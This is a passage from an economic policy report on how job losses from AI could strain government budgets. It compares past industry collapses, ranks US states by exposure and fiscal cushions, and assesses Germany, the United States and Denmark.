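| Case | Jobs lost, as a share of the whole country's jobs | Period |
|---|---|---|
| American factories and Chinese imports | 1.1 to 1.5 percent | 7 years |
| American coal mines | 0.2 percent | 21 years |
| British coal mines | About 0.9 percent | 23 years, mostly the first 13 |
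| East Germany | About 9 percent of jobs in east and west together | 4 years |

The other three were small relative to the national economy but devastated particular places. Losses from AI would probably be spread more widely. Dynan and colleagues point out that the occupations most at risk employ people all over the country and would lose jobs at different times. They conclude that AI is less likely than Chinese imports were to set off downward spirals in local public finances and business confidence, but that finding a new job would not necessarily be easier.

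The worst local budget collapses happened where a single industry paid for a third of the budget, and few places depend that heavily on one kind of office work. But a widely spread shock can still hurt local budgets. Feler and Senses estimate that when trade lowered household incomes by 1 percent, local governments lost 2 percent of their own revenue. If AI lowered household incomes by 3 percent everywhere and the same relationship held, local governments would lose about 6 percent. The estimate comes from comparing places with each other, so it may not carry over to a shock that hits everywhere at once.

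The wider the losses, the fewer places remain to pay for them. If the regions in trouble produce a share s of the country's GDP and need outside support worth a share n of their own GDP, the other regions have to give up this share of theirs:

Cost to the other regions = s × n ÷ (1 − s)

In 1991, East Germany produced about 7 percent of united Germany's GDP and needed transfers worth about 50 percent of its own GDP, which cost the west about 4 percent of its GDP (0.07 × 0.5 ÷ 0.93). AI might leave some regions needing transfers of only 5 percent of their GDP. The other regions would then pay 0.4 percent of their own GDP if the needy regions produced 7 percent of the country's output, 5 percent if they produced half, and 20 percent if they produced four fifths. State governments would run into this problem first, since Feler and Senses found that state aid to local governments fell when the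 whole state was in trouble.

AI would also affect people who pay more tax than the factory workers did. In the factory towns, employment fell nearly three times as much among adults without any college education as among those with some. Factory wages then averaged about $44,000 a year in 2007 dollars. Under 2026 rules, the federal government collects about 20 percent of the cost of a $40,000 job and 26 percent of the cost of a $100,000 job. Most benefits are capped or replace a smaller share of a high salary. Each dollar of wages lost to AI would therefore probably cost governments more in lost taxes and less in benefits than in the four cases.

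Fewer displaced office workers could turn to disability insurance (SSDI), too. Applicants must be unable to do any job that exists in significant numbers in the national economy, even if no employer would actually hire them. A 55-year-old miner with a ruined back and no other skills may pass this test, but an accountant with the same back usually fails because she can still do a desk job. If AI eliminated many kinds of desk job across the country, more people would qualify under the same rule, although the government has historically been slow to update its lists of existing jobs. Until it did, more of the cost would fall on households' savings and on early retirement benefits.

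The places that coped best with Chinese imports offer less reassurance about AI than they might seem to. Raleigh and North Hickory, both in North Carolina, faced very strong import competition. In Raleigh, 34 percent of working-age adults had a college degree and 17 percent worked in manufacturing, compared with 16 and 43 percent in North Hickory. Across exposed zones, those with many graduates eventually regained their employment rates, partly because people moved away to jobs elsewhere. Zones with few graduates also lost jobs outside manufacturing. AI threatens the kind of work graduates do, and if it did so everywhere at once, moving would help much less.

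A rich country can bear a large cost for a long time. In the main case of the worked example, the cost peaks at 1.2 percent of GDP a year, well below what West Germany paid for most of a decade. But West Germany could tax an economy that the collapse in the East had hardly touched. With AI, the unharmed income would be mostly profits and the pay of people who kept their jobs. Much of that income would be in the same cities as the people who had lost their jobs, and current American law taxes the profits more lightly than the wages they replaced.

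## Which American states could absorb a fast transition?

In the regions that lost an industry, schools and hospitals kept running where a larger government replaced the lost tax revenue. An American town usually turns to its state first, and a state can help only while its own finances are sound. No state has been through a fast AI transition, so the best available guide to which states could manage one is what they tax, what they have saved and what their laws allow.

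### Five measures

The size of the shock depends on how exposed a state's jobs are to AI. Pay matters as much as headcount, because a state that taxes income loses more revenue from one lost salary of $200,000 than from three lost salaries of $50,000.

How fast a state's revenue falls depends on how much it relies on income tax. Personal income tax supplied 33.7 percent of state tax revenue in fiscal year 2025 and general sales tax 30.9 percent, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How States Raise Their Tax Dollars* (2026). Among the 41 states with a broad income tax, its share ranged from 7.7 percent in North Dakota to 63.7 percent in Oregon. With corporate income tax added, Axios' *Oregon relies on income taxes more than any state* (2026) puts Oregon at 71 percent, Massachusetts and New York at 67 and California at 60. The combined figure doesn't show that corporate tax may partly offset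 losses from personal income tax, since displacement cuts wages but may raise profits. It also doesn't show how much a state relies on a few very rich people, which can cause a large loss of revenue even in a year when nobody is laid off.

The more solvent a state's unemployment insurance (UI) trust fund is, the longer the state could pay benefits before it had to take a federal loan, which would cost both the state budget and employers money.

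A rainy day fund gives a state time to make other adjustments. At the end of fiscal 2026, the median state could have run for 47.9 days on its fund alone, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fiscal 50*. States vary widely. A year earlier, Wyoming had enough for 320.2 days and New Jersey had none (Pew Charitable Trusts (2026)).

Room to act is what a state could do once its savings ran low. It depends on who must approve a tax increase, how much debt the state already has, whether its pension funds are short of money, and how often its legislature meets. The National Association of State Budget Officers' *Fiscal Survey of States* (2026) counts 30 states that budget every year and 19 that mostly budget for two years at a time. No single number captures room to act, but it can matter more than the other measures.

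In the worked example for one state, losing 5 percent of labor income cost the general budget nearly 4 percent of its tax revenue, or about two weeks of spending a year. The median reserve of 47.9 days would run out at the end of the fourth year, but the gap would stay open until year 10 and total about 73 days of spending. If the state lost 10 percent of its labor income, the gap would last until year 17 and total about 240 days. Six states had reserves of more than 100 days at the end of fiscal 2025, and only Wyoming had more than 240.

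### Which states have the most exposed jobs?

The most detailed state estimates come from *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (March 2026), a report by Digital Planet, a research center at Tufts University. The report tries to go beyond exposure and estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate within two to five years. The researchers combined published scores of how far AI can affect each occupation's tasks, records of whether people using Anthropic's model Claude hand over a task or work on it with the model, and estimates of how reliably a model can finish a task by itself. They used these to estimate the percentage of jobs lost in each occupation under slower and faster adoption, then applied the percentages to the mix of occupations in each metropolitan area and state.

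In the middle scenario, 9.3 million of 151 million jobs are at risk, or 6.2 percent. Massachusetts has the highest share of any state, at 7.35 percent (Jonas 2026, *Massachusetts tops U.S. in AI job loss risk, Tufts report says*, Boston.com), though the District of Columbia's is higher, at 11.3 percent. Virginia, Maryland, Washington and Colorado come next. These six places would also lose the largest share of their income. Wyoming, Mississippi and Louisiana have the lowest shares of jobs at risk. About four in ten of the lost jobs would be in California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois.

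The jobs at risk account for 6.2 percent of employment but about 7.5 percent of wages and salaries, so their average pay is roughly a fifth higher than that of all American jobs. A state with an income tax could therefore lose more revenue than the job counts alone suggest.

The index is a weak forecast. Its estimate of national job losses ranges from 2.7 million to 19.5 million, depending on how fast employers adopt AI. If Massachusetts kept its place relative to the country, it would lose 2 to 15 percent of its jobs. Its mix of occupations adds only about a fifth to the national rate. The uncertainty about the size of the national shock is therefore many times larger than the difference between the most exposed state and the average one. Digital Planet left out new jobs that AI might create because it found the evidence on them too thin. It also assumed that the occupations AI helps most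 will shrink most, which rules out cases like radiology, where AI can help workers without shrinking the occupation.

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) breaks 923 occupations into more than 32,000 skills, matches them against over 13,000 AI tools, and adds up the wages attached to the skills those tools could perform. In technology occupations alone, these skills account for 2.2 percent of all wages. The share is highest in Washington, at 4.2 percent, followed by Virginia at 3.6 and California at 3.0. Including administrative, financial and professional work raises the total to 11.7 percent.

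The ranking changes in the broad version, where South Dakota, Utah and Delaware score higher than California because finance and office administration make up more of their economies. Tennessee, Ohio, Iowa and Virginia score between about 11 and 13 percent. Virginia's exposure is mainly in finance and technology, while Iowa's and Ohio's is spread over many industries. Gross domestic product, income per person and unemployment each explain less than 5 percent of the differences between states, so a rich state with low unemployment may still be highly exposed.

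Chopra and colleagues warn that their index measures what AI tools can do and does not predict job losses. They checked the narrow version by sorting states into three groups and comparing these with groups based on actual use of Claude. The groupings matched for 69 percent of states, compared with a little over a third expected by chance. They had no similar check for the broad version, which moves South Dakota ahead of California. The catalogue also dates from 2025, before employers had much experience with AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

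*The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) provides a third measure, which also relies on Claude usage and gives double weight to tasks that people hand over completely. Massachusetts, New York, California and the Washington, D.C., area score between 13 and 17 percent, while Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota score between 10 and 11 percent. Arizona and Georgia are among the 15 most exposed states.

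All three put the same places at the top and bottom, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of them use the same company's data and the third was checked against it. They leave doubt about states with many back offices and few programmers. If AI first takes over software work and analysis, Massachusetts and Washington will be affected soonest. If it first takes over claims, billing and bookkeeping, South Dakota, where several banks run their credit card operations, could be hit as hard as either.

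### Six states

The six states below differ as much as any in the country. The rainy day fund figures are for the end of fiscal 2025, and the unemployment insurance (UI) figures are for the start of 2026.

| State | AI exposure | Main taxes | UI trust fund | Rainy day fund | Room to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Highest share of any state, 7.35% of jobs | 67% from personal and corporate income tax | Still repaying about $3.9 billion from the pandemic | About $8 billion, close to the median in days | Legislature can raise existing taxes by majority vote |
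| California | High share, and the most jobs at risk | 60% from personal and corporate income tax | Empty, with a $21.4 billion federal loan | About two months, down 29 days in a year | Tax increases need two thirds of both houses; large internal funds to borrow from |
| Washington | Among the highest shares | 74.6% from sales and gross receipts | No federal loan; taxes more than the first $70,000 of pay | 12.8 days | Budget must balance over four years |
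| Colorado | Among the highest shares | Personal income tax is the largest source | Multiple of 0.40 | Down 22 days in a year | Voters must approve tax increases |
| Texas | Among the five largest numbers of jobs at risk | Sales tax; no personal income tax | No federal loan; taxes only the first $9,000 of pay | More than $20 billion | Constitution bans a personal income tax; regular session every second year |
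| Alaska | Low | Severance tax; no personal income tax or state sales tax | Multiple of 2.45 | 154.7 days | Investment fund of more than $80 billion |

**Massachusetts** has the most exposed workforce but could pay for a moderate shock. Digital Planet expects the Boston area to lose about $20 billion of income a year in its middle scenario. At the state's 5 percent tax rate, that would reduce income tax revenue by somewhat less than $1 billion a year, because part of the area is in New Hampshire. The state's rainy day fund holds about $8 billion. Massachusetts must also put most of its capital gains revenue above a set threshold into that fund, so it saves some of the money from a stock market boom before the legislature can spend it.

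Massachusetts collects an extra 4 percent on income above $1 million, which voters approved in 2022. The tax brings in billions of dollars and makes the budget depend more on a small number of people. Federal tax changes are also reducing the state's revenue by $664 million in fiscal 2026 and $282 million in 2027, according to Dadayan and Schwabish in *Slowdown Season*.

Massachusetts's weak point is unemployment insurance. The state sold $2.7 billion of bonds to repay its pandemic loan and still owed about $1.86 billion of that at the start of 2026. It is also repaying $2.03 billion of federal emergency money that it had overdrawn, under a January 2025 settlement with the U.S. Department of Labor. Its maximum benefit is more than $1,000 a week. The Pioneer Institute's *AI Job Displacement and Employer Hesitancy* puts the jobs at risk in the state at more than 260,000. If half of those workers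 drew $1,000 a week for 26 weeks, the cost would be about $3.4 billion on top of ordinary claims.

**California** relies on taxing rich people, whose incomes rise and fall with share prices. Breckinridge, an investment firm that buys state and local bonds, set out the figures in November 2025. Personal income tax supplies nearly 60 percent of the state's general fund. Households with incomes above $1 million earn 22 percent of all personal income and pay 39 percent of the tax, and about a quarter of their income is capital gains. Since 2006, a 10 percent change in the S&P 500 has coincided with a change of about 4 percent in the state's tax revenue.

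By that ratio, a 10 percent rise in share prices would bring California about as much revenue as the layoffs in the worked example would cost it. So California could come through the early part of the timing gap better than states with far fewer exposed workers, provided investors stayed optimistic. Its tax revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 15.1 percent higher than a year earlier after inflation, while many of its technology companies were hiring less.

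California's tax revenue from wages and capital gains could fall at the same time. Payroll in the two sectors that hold most AI jobs has grown from 17 to more than 21 percent of the state's total, so the same companies now matter more to both. Breckinridge estimates that a 40 percent drop in share prices would cut the state's tax revenue by 16 percent. Its figures imply a general fund of about $218 billion, so the loss would be about $35 billion a year. The rainy day fund held about $36 billion after the state drew it down by $12.3 billion in fiscal 2025. One bad year in the stock market could therefore use up nearly all of the fund, leaving little to cover the effects of layoffs.

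Breckinridge still thinks California would cope, although it considers a lower credit rating "very possible" after a sharp fall in the market. The state can borrow more than $85 billion from its own special funds, equal to 39 percent of general fund spending. Bond debt has halved since 2012, to 2.4 percent of the state's economy, and the unfunded part of its pensions has shrunk from 3.4 to 2.3 percent. Voters amended the constitution in 2014 to require yearly deposits into the rainy day fund and early repayment of debt. These are good reasons to expect California to keep paying its bills, but weaker reasons to expect it to avoid cuts, because it must repay what it borrows from special funds. Breckinridge aims to keep California bonds to 5 percent or less of its usual portfolios, compared with about 18 percent in the benchmarks.

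**Washington**'s workforce is vulnerable to automation, but its tax revenue is relatively sheltered. Axios' *The hidden costs of low-tax states* (2026) reports that sales and gross receipts taxes brought in 74.6 percent of the state's tax revenue in 2025. The gross receipts tax applies to a business's income before costs are deducted, so an insurer that replaces 800 clerks with software owes the same tax if its sales don't change. The state also taxes software vendors' receipts from customers in Washington, and in 2025 it extended its sales tax to custom software and many information technology services. Washington therefore loses little revenue at first when money moves from wages to AI vendors, and it may gain some.

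Washington's problem is its small reserves. Its rainy day fund held 12.8 days of spending, the lowest of any state except New Jersey. Counting leftover budget money, the state had 27.7 days, the lowest in the country. Suppose Washington lost 3 cents of tax for each dollar of lost wages, instead of the 7 cents in the worked example, because unemployed people buy less. A 5 percent fall in labor income would then cost about six days of spending a year, and the fund would last two years. A state that taxed wages would use up the same fund within a year. In both cases nothing would be left for a recession, and federal job cuts have already worsened Washington's forecasts.

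**Colorado** looks weaker than its prosperous economy would suggest, partly because of the Taxpayer's Bill of Rights, which voters added to the state constitution in 1992. It requires a popular vote on any tax increase and makes the state refund revenue that grows faster than population and prices. The state therefore has to return money in a boom that it could otherwise have saved, and it can't raise taxes quickly in a slump to replace lost revenue.

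In an August 2025 special session, Colorado lawmakers authorized withdrawing up to $300 million from the state's reserve to help close a deficit caused by federal tax changes. Dadayan and Schwabish report that these changes will cost Colorado more than $1 billion over two years and leave its reserve below the state's legal target of 15 percent of spending. The state's unemployment insurance trust fund holds $1.1 billion, enough to pay the average national benefit for 26 weeks to about 90,000 people. If Colorado's share of jobs at risk is between the national 6.2 percent and Massachusetts' 7.35 percent, roughly 180,000 to 215,000 of its jobs are at risk.

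Colorado plans ahead better than most states. Pew Charitable Trusts looked for states that regularly study slow changes in the economy and use the results in their budgets, and found six that do this fully: Colorado, Florida, Montana, New Mexico, Utah and Virginia. The list of main long-term pressures in Colorado's budget request for fiscal 2027 covers population, benefit caseloads, climate, energy and natural resources, but does not include job losses from AI.

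**Texas** would protect its budget better than its workers. It has no personal income tax, so it would lose revenue only as displaced households spent less. Its rainy day fund, which receives part of the tax on oil and gas, is one of the largest in the country. Texas also hasn't expanded Medicaid, so most laid-off adults without children would add nothing to its health spending.

Texas's unemployment insurance is thinly financed because employers pay tax on only the first $9,000 of each worker's wages. In 2021 the state used about $7 billion of federal relief money to repay its pandemic loan and refill its unemployment fund, and it could not count on such help again. Its reserves outside the rainy day fund have also fallen fast. Total balances dropped by 95.3 days of spending in fiscal 2025, more than in any other state, although Pew Charitable Trusts notes that states often spend unusually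 large leftover balances on one-time projects.

The Texas legislature's calendar could matter more than any of this. Lawmakers meet for 140 days from January 2027 and write a budget that runs through August 2029. If layoffs surged in the summer of 2027, the next regular session would be 18 months away, and only the governor could call lawmakers back sooner.

**Alaska** has few of the jobs that AI threatens, a well-stocked unemployment insurance fund and 154.7 days of reserves, but its budget depends on oil. Its tax revenue in late 2025 was 10.1 percent lower than a year before. It was still 170.4 percent above its 15-year trend, mostly because that trend had fallen so far. Energy prices have moved sharply since early 2026.

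Alaska is also an example of how a reserve can run out. In 2013 it had about $16 billion in savings, more than two years of spending. When oil prices collapsed the next year, the legislature covered the deficits from savings, introduced no broad tax, and had about $2 billion left by 2019. The savings gave the state a long time to adjust, but the revenue didn't come back. A reserve that size would outlast most versions of the gap before productivity gains arrive, but it couldn't make up for a permanent loss of revenue.

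Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests past oil money in shares, bonds and property around the world, saved the state. Alaska now spends about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, which pays for more than half of its general budget. Because the fund owns shares in the large technology companies, the state collects a little of the profit from AI even though it has hardly any AI industry.

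### Where the measures disagree

Each state has at least one measure that conflicts with the others, so combining them into a single score would mislead. For example, CT Mirror (2026) reports that Connecticut's rainy day fund rose from $4.1 billion to $4.3 billion in fiscal 2025, enough to cover 67.4 days of spending, while the median state's reserves shrank. Yet its unemployment insurance trust fund held only $150 million at the start of 2026, enough to pay about 12,000 people the national average benefit for 26 weeks. A wave of layoffs would put Connecticut in debt to the federal government within months, though its schools and hospitals would have money for years.

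Wyoming and North Dakota have large reserves and few jobs exposed to automation, but they built those reserves because their mineral tax revenue swings so much. If energy prices fell while layoffs spread elsewhere, they would need the money to replace their own lost revenue. Both could happen at once, because oil demand falls when the national economy is weak.

The rainy day figure can also be misleading. New Jersey reported zero days, but it keeps leftover money in other accounts. Counting those accounts, five states had smaller cushions than New Jersey: Washington, Maryland, Louisiana, Mississippi and Illinois.

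State totals also hide local damage. Breckinridge considers Washington, Virginia, Colorado, New Hampshire and Massachusetts reasonably able to manage a transition, but expects some of their towns and counties to suffer more, because states usually cut aid to local governments in a recession. A state could balance its budget by passing the loss on to them. Digital Planet finds the highest shares of jobs at risk in places such as San Jose, Durham and Boulder, where a university or a cluster of technology firms dominates the job market.

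### What states did after 2008

The last time revenue collapsed almost everywhere, states used every tool at once. In the spring of 2009, state tax revenue was about 17 percent lower than a year earlier, and personal income tax revenue had fallen by more than a quarter. Before the recession, the median rainy day fund held about 5 percent of a year's spending, compared with 13 percent now, so reserves could cover the lost revenue only briefly.

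States cut spending quickly. About 40 of them reduced budgets already passed for fiscal 2009, by roughly $31 billion in all. NASBO's *Spring 2025 Fiscal Survey* (2025) shows that general fund spending fell by 3.8 percent that year and 5.7 percent in fiscal 2010. It had fallen only twice in the previous three decades, by less than 1 percent each time. After inflation, the two-year drop was 12 percent, and spending did not return to its 2008 level until fiscal 2017, when the states had millions more residents.

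States also raised taxes and fees by about $24 billion for fiscal 2010. California temporarily increased its sales tax, income tax and vehicle fees, put state employees on unpaid leave, and in July 2009 paid some of its bills with IOUs. Massachusetts raised its sales tax from 5 to 6.25 percent. Washington's legislature taxed candy, soda and bottled water in 2010, and voters repealed the taxes that November. Texas relied on federal money in 2009. When that ran out in 2011, it cut school funding by about $5 billion over two years while leaving billions in its rainy day fund.

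Layoffs lasted longest, with state and local governments cutting roughly 700,000 jobs between 2008 and 2013, about half of them in local schools. Most of those cuts came after the recession officially ended, when private employers were already hiring. These layoffs slowed the recovery that would have restored government revenue.

Congress sent states about $140 billion to help close their budget shortfalls, mostly by paying a larger share of Medicaid. The money covered perhaps a third of those shortfalls. Most of it was gone by mid-2011, before revenue had recovered, and the states then made some of their deepest cuts.

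The timing gap could do as much damage with a smaller shock. In the worked example, a state loses about 4 percent of its revenue, far less than in 2009, but the loss continues for most of a decade. A 17 percent drop forces a legislature to act and gets the attention of Congress, while a state can cover a 4 percent drop for a year or two by delaying repairs, leaving jobs unfilled and drawing on reserves. It could therefore use up its savings before anyone agreed that the loss was lasting.

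### State finances in 2026

States are already using some of those methods, although the economy is growing and unemployment is low. The median rainy day fund fell from 54.5 days of spending in fiscal 2024 to 49.1 in 2025 and 47.9 in 2026. This is the first time it has fallen two years in a row outside a recession, in records that go back to at least 2000. The budgets states passed for fiscal 2026 implied a rise to 53.6 days, but 14 states drew on their funds, and in 15 others the funds grew more slowly than spending.

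The underlying weakness is revenue. It peaked at 15 percent above its long-term trend in 2022, when federal pandemic aid and high inflation raised collections, and had fallen to 2.2 percent below trend by the end of 2025. Personal income tax, the tax most exposed to displacement, was furthest below trend, at 4.8 percent, before displacement had begun on any significant scale. Corporate income tax was 2.9 percent below trend and general sales tax was 2.5 percent below.

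Much of this resulted from states' own choices. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, states made the largest net tax cuts ever recorded in dollars, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Some were one-time rebates, but permanent rate cuts reduce revenue every year. Iowa's total collections were 16.5 percent below trend in late 2025, and its income tax collections were 25.6 percent below. Many states also gave public employees across-the-board raises, which are as hard to reverse as tax cuts.

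Dadayan and Schwabish collected forecasts from 31 states early in the fiscal 2027 budget season and found that the median state expected tax revenue to grow by 2.3 percent, after 4.1 percent growth in fiscal 2025. Later data look a little better, with most states meeting or beating their revenue targets when NASBO surveyed them between August and October 2026. The budgets they passed still hold general fund spending almost flat, make targeted cuts, eliminate unfilled jobs, and change Medicaid. New tax changes will slightly reduce combined state revenue.

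Nevada is one of the few states in clearly good fiscal shape, with revenue above both trend and forecast. Revenue in seven states was below trend and behind budget forecasts through May 2026: Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Missouri, Nebraska and Texas. The shift of Medicaid and food aid costs to the states has only begun, and it will reach most budgets over the next two years. States will therefore be less able to absorb a wave of layoffs in 2027 and 2028, whatever their exposure to automation.

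### Groups of states

The evidence supports rough groups better than a ranking. Some states could move from one to another within a year.

| Group | States | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Best placed | Alaska, Wyoming, North Dakota | Few exposed jobs and more than 130 days of reserves; a fall in energy prices is the larger risk |
| Could cover several years | Massachusetts, Texas, Connecticut, Idaho, Kentucky, Arkansas | Reserves near or above the median, with a weakness elsewhere, such as UI in Massachusetts and Connecticut |
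| Depend on the stock market | California, New York | Income tax from high earners could pay for the gap or disappear during it |
| Little time | Washington, Colorado, Maryland, Virginia, Illinois, Delaware | Many exposed jobs, with thin or shrinking reserves |
| Uncertain | South Dakota, Utah, Ohio, Tennessee | Their risk depends on whether AI replaces back-office work as readily as technical work |

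Massachusetts belongs in a better group than its exposure suggests because it has savings and can raise taxes by an ordinary vote. In Digital Planet's fastest scenario, which roughly doubles the job losses, it would probably move down to the group with little time. New York's taxes resemble California's, but its rainy day fund is smaller and below the national median. Its total reserves grew by 25 days in fiscal 2025 and its revenue is above trend, but it expects federal tax and benefit changes to cost it $3.4 billion in fiscal 2027.

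Maryland is in a worse position than its wealth suggests. It has one of the most exposed workforces, and about one in six of the recent federal layoffs happened there. It had only 32.5 days of total balances, and its governor has proposed using reserves to balance the fiscal 2027 budget. Virginia also depends on federal jobs, relies on personal income tax even more heavily than California does, and spent almost all of its leftover budget money in fiscal 2025. Washington State's tax system would slow its losses, so a modest increase in its savings would move it up a group.

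New data could change these groups. The most useful would be UI claims by occupation in Massachusetts, Virginia and Washington, because a lasting rise among programmers, analysts and claims processors would be evidence of displacement rather than an estimate of exposure. A sustained fall in technology shares would move California and New York down even if nobody lost a job. The Department of Labor's next solvency figures, for January 2027, will show whether UI funds are still refilling while unemployment is low. SNAP error rates will matter from October 2027, because layoffs could cost a state with a rate above 10 percent more in food aid than in lost income tax from its lowest-paid workers.

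## Which national governments could absorb a fast transition?

Unlike an American state, a national government can borrow to pay its running costs. How much it would need to borrow depends on how heavily it taxes wages, how well it supports people without work, and whether it can tax the profits from AI. How long it could keep borrowing depends on its existing debt, the interest rate investors demand, and whether it borrows in a currency it controls.

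Of the four countries below, Denmark looks best placed. The United States could borrow for a long time but would leave displaced workers with most of the loss. Germany could afford the cost, but European Union rules might force it to cut spending before output grew. The Philippines might never get the output gains.

### What each country taxes

OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives comparable figures for the OECD's 38 members, which are mostly rich countries. They cover every level of government, so the American row includes state and local taxes. (Social contributions are payroll taxes.)

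| Country | All taxes, percent of GDP, 2024 | Personal income tax and social contributions, percent of tax revenue, 2023 | Consumption taxes, percent of tax revenue, 2023 | Corporate income tax, percent of tax revenue, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 45.2 | 57.4 | 28.2 | 8.4 |
| France | 43.5 | 54.7 | 25.8 | 5.4 |
| Germany | 38.0 | 64.8 | 26.7 | 6.0 |
| United Kingdom | 34.4 | 49.3 | 30.2 | 9.7 |
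| United States | 25.6 | 63.5 | 16.6 | 8.6 |
| OECD average | 34.1 | 49.2 | 31.3 | 11.9 |

Germany and the United States depend on income tax and social contributions to about the same degree, but Germany collects 24 percent of GDP from them and the United States 16 percent. Germany also raises about 10 percent of GDP from consumption taxes, compared with about 4 percent in the United States. Revenue from consumption taxes holds up better after layoffs, but these taxes capture little of what employers pay AI vendors, since businesses can usually reclaim the value-added tax (VAT) on what they buy.

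Tax revenue in rich countries has recently become more dependent on wages. Between 2023 and 2024, personal income tax revenue rose as a share of GDP in 28 of 36 OECD countries, and social contributions rose in 26. The OECD (2025) links the rise in income tax revenue to governments raising effective tax rates on labor to meet spending pressures.

### Why strong benefits cut both ways

A generous welfare state moves the cost of a layoff from the household to the government. The formula from the worked example can be used to calculate how much, again assuming that 5 percent of labor income disappears and that labor income is 57 percent of GDP in each country.

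Dividing income tax and social contributions by labor income gives a tax rate of about 42% in Germany, 44% in Denmark and 29% in the United States. The U.S. rate is close to the 30% in the worked example. This method slightly overstates the lost revenue in every country, because people also pay income tax on pensions and investments. Denmark's figure is probably the most inflated, since Denmark also taxes unemployment benefits.

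Germany pays most unemployed people 60 percent of their former take-home pay, or 67 percent if they have children, which is about 35 cents for each euro the job cost the employer. Denmark pays up to 90 percent of former pay but caps the benefit at about 21,000 kroner (a little over $3,000) a month, which is under half of an average wage, and takes back about a third of it in tax. The table assumes that 80 percent of displaced workers qualify in both countries. For the United States, it uses the $50 billion that current law would pay. It also assumes Germany and Denmark can tax only a quarter of the saved wages as profit, at 25 percent, because much of the money would go to foreign AI firms.

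| First year, cents per euro or dollar of lost wages | Germany | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax lost on wages | 42 | 44 | 30 |
| Benefits paid | 28 | 24 | 5.5 |
| Tax gained on profits | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Net cost to government | 64 | 62 | 28 |
| Income lost by households | 30 | 32 | 64.5 |
| Gap, percent of GDP | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The same taxes and benefits that make the European gap more than twice the American one also keep European households' losses to less than half those of American households.

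The difference narrows once households cut back. If they spend 60 cents less for each euro or dollar of lost income, demand falls by about 0.5 percent of GDP in Germany and 1.1 percent in the United States. Tax revenue then falls by another 0.2 percent of GDP in Germany and 0.3 percent in the United States. Weak stabilizers save the government money at first, but it loses some of those savings in tax revenue as shops and restaurants lose customers.

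High taxes also help later, because Germany collects about 38 cents of each extra euro of output, while American governments collect 27 cents of each extra dollar. Germany would need 4.8 percent more output to close its first-year gap. That is only slightly more than the 4.5 percent needed in the main American case, which has a much smaller gap but assumes lasting benefits.

### Germany and the deficit rules

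German unemployment benefits last up to 12 months for most workers and up to 24 for those aged 58 or over. After that, people can claim a lower, means-tested payment. If half of the displaced workers received support worth a quarter of what their jobs had cost, the gap would be about 1.4 percent of GDP in the second year.

Germany's best-known stabilizer is short-time pay for employees on reduced hours, which works well when a firm's orders will return. In eastern Germany after 1990 it mostly delayed unemployment, and it would do the same for claims clerks replaced by software. It is also expensive. The federal employment agency began 2020 with reserves of about €26 billion and used them up during the pandemic, much as American trust funds ran out.

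EU rules limit how long Germany could let its automatic stabilizers run. Member countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. Since 2024 each government has also agreed to a path for its spending over four to seven years. The path excludes interest and the cyclical part of unemployment benefits, and a government doesn't break it when tax revenue falls without a change in the law. These exceptions help in a recession, but benefits for people whose occupations had disappeared might count as structural, as they might in CBO's method, and the 3 percent limit has none of these exceptions.

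Germany's deficit was 2.7 percent of GDP in 2024, and adding the first-year gap would bring it to 4.5 percent. If the EU placed Germany under its excessive deficit procedure, Germany would normally have to improve its underlying balance by at least 0.5 percent of GDP a year, which would give it about three years to get back to the 3 percent limit. In the worked example, output gains only begin in the third year. Enforcement is weak, however, and the EU has never fined a country for an excessive deficit. It also suspended the limits from 2020 to 2023 and could do so again in a severe downturn, though rising unemployment might not qualify if GDP were also rising.

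Germany at least starts with debt of little more than 60 percent of GDP, while France would face the same shock with debt above 110 percent. France's deficit was 5.8 percent of GDP in 2024, and it has been under the EU's excessive deficit procedure since July of that year. Fitch lowered its credit rating to A+ in September 2025. France also pays unusually generous unemployment benefits to high earners, with a maximum of more than €8,000 a month, so a wave of layoffs among lawyers and analysts would cost it more per person than it would cost almost any other country.

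Neither government controls its currency. The European Central Bank can buy a country's bonds if investors panic, but its main program for doing so requires, among other things, that the country follow the EU's fiscal rules.

### The United States

The American gap is small next to the country's existing deficit. Fitch expects a general government deficit of 7.9 percent of GDP in 2026 and debt above 120 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fitch Warns of Uneven US Credit Outlook for H2 2026, Downgrades Loom*. These figures are higher than CBO's partly because they include state and local governments. *IMF Rings Alarm* (Liyanage, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects debt of 142 percent of GDP by 2031, and that stabilizing it would take tax increases or spending cuts worth 4 percent of GDP. That adjustment is five times the first-year gap under current benefit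 law.

The United States can carry such debts because it borrows in dollars, which banks and governments everywhere want to hold. It can't run out of its own currency, although borrowing too much can still cause inflation or higher interest rates. It also taxes the American companies that lead in AI. Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* (2026) reports that American pre-tax corporate earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, over the past year. Corporate tax raises about 2.2 percent of GDP, so if receipts grew at the same rate, they would bring in another 0.7 percent of GDP, nearly enough to cover the gap. They will probably grow more slowly, because companies can deduct the cost of new servers immediately.

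Hosting the AI industry is also a risk. Fitch estimates that investment in information technology added 1.4 percentage points to American growth in the first quarter of 2026 (The Next Web, *An AI correction is now a top global credit risk, Fitch says*). A long fall in AI shares and investment could therefore weaken growth, employment and tax revenue at the same time, though Fitch thinks markets could absorb a modest pullback.

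Investors' debt forecasts depend heavily on whether the productivity gains arrive. The Financial Express' *What AI windfall?* quotes the economist Kevin Khang, who expects American debt to be around 120 percent of output by the late 2030s if AI speeds up growth, and 180 percent if AI disappoints and borrowing costs rise. He thinks the first outcome is more likely.

### Denmark

Denmark would have a gap as large as Germany's but could pay for it out of its budget surplus, which was about 4.5 percent of GDP in 2024. Even a gap of 1.8 percent of GDP would leave a surplus. Public debt was also low in 2024, at about 30 percent of GDP. This budget room matters more than any feature of Danish unemployment insurance.

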